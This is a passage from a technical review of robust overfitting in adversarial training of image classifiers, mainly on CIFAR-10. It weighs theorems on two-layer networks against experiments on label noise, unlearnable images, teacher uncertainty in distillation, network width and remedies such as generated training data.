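More examples help in all of these results. They slow the memorization of each example and increase the radius up to which interpolation is harmless. Li and Li's positive result in the previous section assumed so many examples that memorization never became important. But the theorems in this section that cover wrong labels or unlearnable examples, like the linear proof, need at least n² coordinates, far more than CIFAR-10 images have.

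### Which of the theorems shows a decline over time?

Li and Li prove that robust test error is high at the end of training. They do not bound it at earlier times, and their argument gives no reason to expect it to be lower then. In the numerical example, the starting weights alone produce a noise score of about ±0.015 on new inputs. The attacked signal score is only 0.000008 at the end of phase 1, so robust test error is already about 50 percent before the network memorizes anything. The gap between robust training error and robust test error then opens because training error falls while test error stays the same.

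The theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out a substantial decline in robust test accuracy in the setting it covers. Its upper bound on robust test error holds at every step after a certain point. If a share β of the labels is flipped at random, the error also cannot fall below β, so after that point it can vary only by the bound's exponentially small second term.

Lee and Chung come closest to proving a decline, although their theorem is about the end of training. One of their lemmas shows that the network's noise responses are still close to their starting values when it has learned u. Together with their limit on the radius, this suggests that robust test error is low then, even when the training set contains unlearnable examples. In the example with ε = 0.5 and σ₀ = 10⁻⁵, an ℓ∞ attack on a noise patch can change a filter's response by only 0.04 at this stage, and the output by less than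 0.001 across ten filters. After the network has memorized a noise patch, the same attack changes the output by 64. Clean test error should stay low throughout, because the filter that memorized the patch hardly responds to new noise. Robust test error thus rises late in training while clean test error does not, as on CIFAR-10.

In this model, however, the network would lose robustness to the full ℓ∞ attack on the learnable training examples at the same time, whereas on CIFAR-10 robust training accuracy keeps improving. Hou and colleagues' proof for ordinary training of very wide networks does compare two points in a training run, but they leave networks that learn features to future work.

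## Experiments that test the explanations

In the theorems on two-layer networks, memorized noise causes robust overfitting. Researchers have looked for such memorization in real image classifiers since 2021, mostly on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The results below use this setting unless otherwise stated. Robust accuracy is 100 percent minus robust error.

### Random labels and noisy labels

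Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so that a network could fit the data only by memorizing individual images. A Wide ResNet still reached nearly 100 percent robust training accuracy when trained with TRADES, which minimizes the clean loss plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for clean and attacked images. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout made little difference. Networks of ordinary size therefore have enough capacity to memorize CIFAR-10 robustly.

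Standard adversarial training failed to converge on the random labels, and changing the architecture, optimizer, attack steps or radius did not help. Dong, Xu and colleagues traced this to unstable gradients. They proved that a small change in the weights can make the gradient of the adversarial loss jump by the same amount as in the stability bound of Xiao and colleagues. When they made small changes to the weights of a network at initialization, the adversarial gradient changed abruptly, while the clean and TRADES gradients changed smoothly. Training that shifted gradually from the clean loss to the adversarial loss could fit random labels too. The jumps thus exist in real networks, but in this experiment they prevented fitting rather than causing a fitted network to generalize badly.

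The group attributed robust overfitting to labels that assign all the probability to one class, even for images close to the decision boundary. Penalizing overconfident predictions removed most of the decline in robust test accuracy across several datasets and architectures.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, gave a related explanation. An attack can make an image more ambiguous, but adversarial training keeps the original label. If attacked images of a cat really deserve the label "cat" with probability 0.9, then labelling all of them "cat" amounts to 10 percent label noise. For attacks computed from the true label probabilities, they prove that the share of wrong labels is, up to sampling error, at least

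(ε/2)·(1 − q)·σ_m/L − (ε²/4)·σ_M.

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels, L limits the slope of that probability as a function of the input, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature. The bound grows with ε when ε is small but becomes negative when ε is large enough. It is also uninformative when q = 1, and many photographs have labels that hardly anyone would dispute.

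Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. They attacked 5,000 training images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the perturbed images with ordinary training. This produced clear overfitting at radius 16/255, whereas training on the unperturbed images produced none. Training on a fixed set involves no inner maximization, so the non-smooth loss in the stability analyses cannot be necessary for overfitting. Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting even at 80/255, which agrees with the smaller generalization errors that Zhang and colleagues measured for training on random perturbations. They also ran adversarial training and found that overfitting was weaker at smaller radii and on subsets of images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

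The robustness test also keeps the original labels, which is a difficulty for the label-noise explanation. A network that gives the original label throughout the ℓ∞ box around each image has no robust error, and CIFAR-10 images from different classes are far enough apart for such a network to exist. The labels are therefore noisy only relative to the features that a particular network can still use under attack.

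Dong, Liu and Shang also trained for much longer than usual, with a fixed learning rate. In a large network, robust test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error rose without falling again, and in a small one it fell throughout. The theorems on two-layer networks do not predict the second fall, because in their models a memorized noise pattern remains in the weights.

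### Natural images or perturbations?

The next studies removed parts of the training signal to find which ones cause the decline. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) compared training against weak attacks, where overfitting is absent, with training against strong ones. Most training images had a small loss under weak attacks, while under strong attacks many had a small loss and many others a large one. According to *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a University of Sydney thesis that summarizes this work, some of the small-loss images cause the decline. A training method that keeps losses from becoming too small reduced the decline.

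This can be compatible with the idea that hard images cause overfitting, though the two seem to conflict. An image can be hard at the best checkpoint and have a small loss later, once the network has memorized it. In that case, limiting how far the loss can fall would also limit memorization.

*Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the natural images from that of the perturbations, and reports that the factor inducing robust overfitting comes from the natural images. The memorized noise in the theorems of Li and Li and of Lee and Chung is also part of the clean input. The result is compatible with the fixed-perturbation experiment if overfitting requires both the natural images and the perturbations. In that case, an attack removes the features the network would ordinarily use to fit an image, and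 the network then memorizes other details of the same image.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes the decline to non-robust features, which are patterns that help classify clean images but that an attacker can change. In this account, the network memorizes features that also help on clean test images, whereas memorized noise helps only on the training set. Both accounts allow clean test accuracy to stay high while robust accuracy falls.

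### Images that 60 networks get wrong

Lee and Chung looked for training images that correspond to the unlearnable examples in their theorem. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, one for each combination of six training methods and ten random seeds, and attacked every training image at each network's best epoch. They call an image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly under attack.

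| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The unlearnable set shrinks from 18 percent of the training images to 3 percent, and Lee and Chung conclude that limited capacity, rather than corrupted data, makes these images unlearnable. However, the learnable set does not grow correspondingly. Under standard adversarial training alone, replacing ResNet-18 with Wide ResNet-34-10 reduces the number of images that all ten seeds get wrong from 8,360 to 2,608, but also reduces the number that all ten get right from 25,927 to 21,277. The number with mixed results rises from 15,713 to 26,115. Larger networks may therefore have memorized some hard images by their best epoch rather than learned robust features for them, and which images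 they memorized may depend on the seed.

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet also have unlearnable images. For the largest network, the published counts of unlearnable and learnable images are identical for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, so one pair is probably a copying error. The CIFAR-10 trend does not depend on the largest network, because the next largest has similar counts.

For ResNet-18, the number of unlearnable images rises steeply with the radius, from 38 at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255, 2,518 at 6/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. This fits with robust overfitting being mild at 2/255. It also makes the label-noise account more concrete by making the set of images with unusable labels depend on both the attack and the network.

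To test whether unlearnable images cause overfitting, Lee and Chung built training sets from ResNet-18's learnable images and replaced between 0 and 20 percent of them with unlearnable ones. Under standard adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell and the gap to training accuracy grew as the share of unlearnable images increased. The loss of the useful images that were replaced cannot be the main reason, because students of an uncertain teacher kept a stable robust test accuracy when trained on the same images, even at 20 percent. The experiment leaves out the 22,884 images on which the 60 networks disagreed, and these may contribute to overfitting on the full dataset.

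A second experiment provides stronger evidence of memorization. Lee and Chung shuffled only the labels of the unlearnable images. ResNet-18 fitted the shuffled labels with nearly 100 percent robust training accuracy, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images thus seem not to help this network classify new images under attack.

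They also followed individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. With standard adversarial training, 10.2 percent of test images lost their robustness and 3.3 percent gained it, a net loss of 6.9 points. With TRADES, the net loss was 3.6 points. Without an attack, the final network correctly classified more than 95 percent of the images that had lost robustness. This matches the theorem's prediction that the network keeps the signal but becomes easier to attack. The network misclassified 52.1 percent of test images under attack at both checkpoints, so the decline accounts for only a small part of robust test error.

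The smaller loss under TRADES is consistent with two explanations. TRADES has smoother gradients, which should help according to the stability analyses. It also compares the network's predictions on attacked images with its predictions on clean images, which are softer targets than ordinary labels.

### Confident and uncertain teachers on CIFAR-10

To test their result on adversarial distillation, Lee and Chung trained student networks with two robust teachers, using five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions on attacked unlearnable images. For ten classes, this entropy can range from 0 to 2.30. The table gives averages for the students, in percent or percentage points.

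| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Final clean accuracy | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Final robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| Fall from peak robust accuracy | 7.23 | 0.53 |
| Final robust generalization gap | 53.2 | 28.1 |

The confident teacher is about eight points more robust than the uncertain one, but its students were less robust than the uncertain teacher's students. Their robustness fell by 7.23 points on average, close to the 6.9 points that networks lost without a teacher, as the theorem predicts for a teacher whose probabilities are nearly 0 or 1. For every distillation method, the fall was between 5.1 and 8.0 points with the confident teacher and between 0.3 and 0.7 points with the uncertain one.

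A gap of 28 points remained even when the decline was almost eliminated. In the theorem, the student of an uncertain teacher has almost no robust test error, but the theorem covers only test inputs that have the learnable feature. Real test sets also contain images that the student never learned to classify robustly.

The two teachers differ in training data, architecture and training method, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of entropy. Lee and Chung therefore tested 19 public models as teachers and found a correlation above 0.9 between a teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images and its student's robustness. The choice of teacher also mattered less at a radius where hardly any images are unlearnable. The students of four teachers differed in robust accuracy by up to 13.6 points at 8/255 but by 2.0 points at 2/255.

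A teacher that is uncertain about unlearnable images may also be less confident about all the others. One could separate these effects by softening the labels of only the unlearnable images. If Lee and Chung are right, this should preserve most of the benefit.

### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that networks lose robustness because they stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps distinguish a car from a cat, but it also raises the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, a network can reduce it further by using features that only cars have instead of wheels.

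To measure this, they recorded how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class, computed the cosine similarity for every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. In a ResNet-18 variant, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, when robust accuracy was 36.9 percent. It was 25.6 at the best epoch, with 47.8 percent accuracy, and 9.0 at the end of training, with 42.5 percent.

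The measure and robustness rise and fall together, but the last checkpoint is more robust than the network at epoch 10 even though its total is much lower. Shared features can therefore explain only part of a network's robustness. The same fall from the best to the last checkpoint occurred on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attack, and in a vision transformer. The fall was small at ε = 2/255 and under distillation. There was little change in the later epochs of ordinary training.

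A linear model by Wei and colleagues supports part of the argument. In this model, adversarial training drops shared features when the perturbation radius exceeds a threshold. They also prove that increasing the weight on these features, up to the weight on class-specific ones, makes correct classification under attack more likely, and that label smoothing (moving some probability from the correct label to the others) raises the threshold. These results don't explain why a network would first learn shared features and later abandon them.

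Memorization could also produce the measured change. If the network increasingly relies on details of individual training images, the average contributions for different classes may become less similar as a side effect. Soft labels should help under either explanation and under the label-noise account, so their success does not favour any of the three.

Wei and colleagues also trained at larger radii and found that robust accuracy fell less, by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. They attribute this to the network learning fewer shared features in the first place. But peak accuracy was also lower at larger radii, and the three falls are 11, 12 and 10 percent of their respective peaks. Explanations in which a larger radius always makes overfitting worse, such as the stability bound, do not predict this levelling off.

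### Wider networks

Li and Li tested their argument about network size by adversarially training 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths for 200 epochs. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest network has about a hundred times as many as the narrowest. Figures are in percent, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Width factor | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
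|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 43.7 | 36.1 |
| 5 | 85.8 | 97.4 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 86.1 | 99.6 | 50.1 | 49.5 |

The narrowest network classifies clean images well but cannot fit the attacked training images, which agrees with the proofs that robust fitting takes more parameters. Li and Li also report that the gap eventually narrows as networks grow. On CIFAR-10 it narrows by only 1.6 points, after training accuracy has almost reached its maximum.

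Robust test accuracy rose with each increase in width. Between widths 1 and 5, it rose by 3 points, while robust training accuracy rose by 33. So networks that memorized more of the training set did not end up less robust, at least when they were also wider. This is further evidence against applying the random-features result on width to such networks.

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the three smallest networks predicted the same class for every image after adversarial training, although ordinary training gave accurate classifiers at the same sizes. The cause could be too little capacity or a failure of optimization. At the two largest sizes, robust training accuracy was above 99 percent and the gap narrowed from 21 to 16 points.

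### No agreed signal or noise in photographs

Photographs, unlike the artificial data in the theorems, have no agreed division into signal and noise. The background may be irrelevant in one image but help to identify a ship in another. The experiments therefore test the mechanisms by analogy, using substitutes such as the loss on hard images or the similarity between classes.

Lee and Chung reconstructed attacked training images from ResNet-18's internal representations. The reconstructions showed recognizable objects for learnable images and distorted shapes or noise for unlearnable ones. This suggests that the network represents the two groups differently, but it does not identify a direction in the weights that stores the noise of a particular photograph.

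The definition of unlearnable images also depends on the outcome of training, so it would be circular to say that networks fail on these images because they are unlearnable. The shuffled-label experiment avoids this circularity because the definition alone does not imply that correct and random labels would lead to the same test curve. Still, ResNet-18 has 5,217 unlearnable images, far more than the handful that the theorem allows.

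### Remedies and the accuracy they reach

Several remedies work, but most agree with more than one theory.

| Remedy | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Theories that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | avoids the decline, leaves a large gap | noise memorization, very wide networks trained on noisy targets |
| Soft labels from an uncertain teacher | decline of 0.53 points instead of 7.23 | unlearnable examples, label noise, shared features |
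| Larger networks | final robust accuracy of 50.1 instead of 43.4 percent | network-size arguments |
| More or generated images | large gains in robust accuracy | two-Gaussian model, noise memorization |
| Weight averaging | reduces the decline but does not reliably remove it | stability bounds, which it halves |

Generated images have helped to produce some of the largest gains. Lee and Chung list public models with their accuracies under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. Three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 with 100 million generated images reach 58.5 percent (ResNet-18), 63.4 percent (Wide ResNet-28-10) and 66.1 percent (Wide ResNet-70-16). With standard adversarial training on the original images, Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 networks peaked at about 45 percent, even under the weaker PGD attack. Better image generators helped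 further, and in 2023 Wang and colleagues reached 70.7 percent with a Wide ResNet-70-16.

The theory of noise memorization predicts such gains from generated images because a network has less opportunity to memorize any one image in a much larger training set. The sample-complexity explanation is harder to apply, because a generator trained only on the 50,000 original images adds no information about the true distribution. The generator and classifier together are one learner with 50,000 examples, so any lower bound on sample size applies to the pair. Their success means that 50,000 images contain enough information for much better robustness than adversarial training alone achieves. The distribution-free results on bagging support the same conclusion.

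The highest CIFAR-10 result on the list is 73.7 percent robust accuracy, from a Wide ResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. Lee and Chung still described it as the state of the art in 2026. The model's clean accuracy is 93.7 percent, so its robust error of 26.3 percent is about four times its clean error. On harder datasets, the most robust teacher models that Lee and Chung used reached 42.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 31.3 percent on Tiny-ImageNet.
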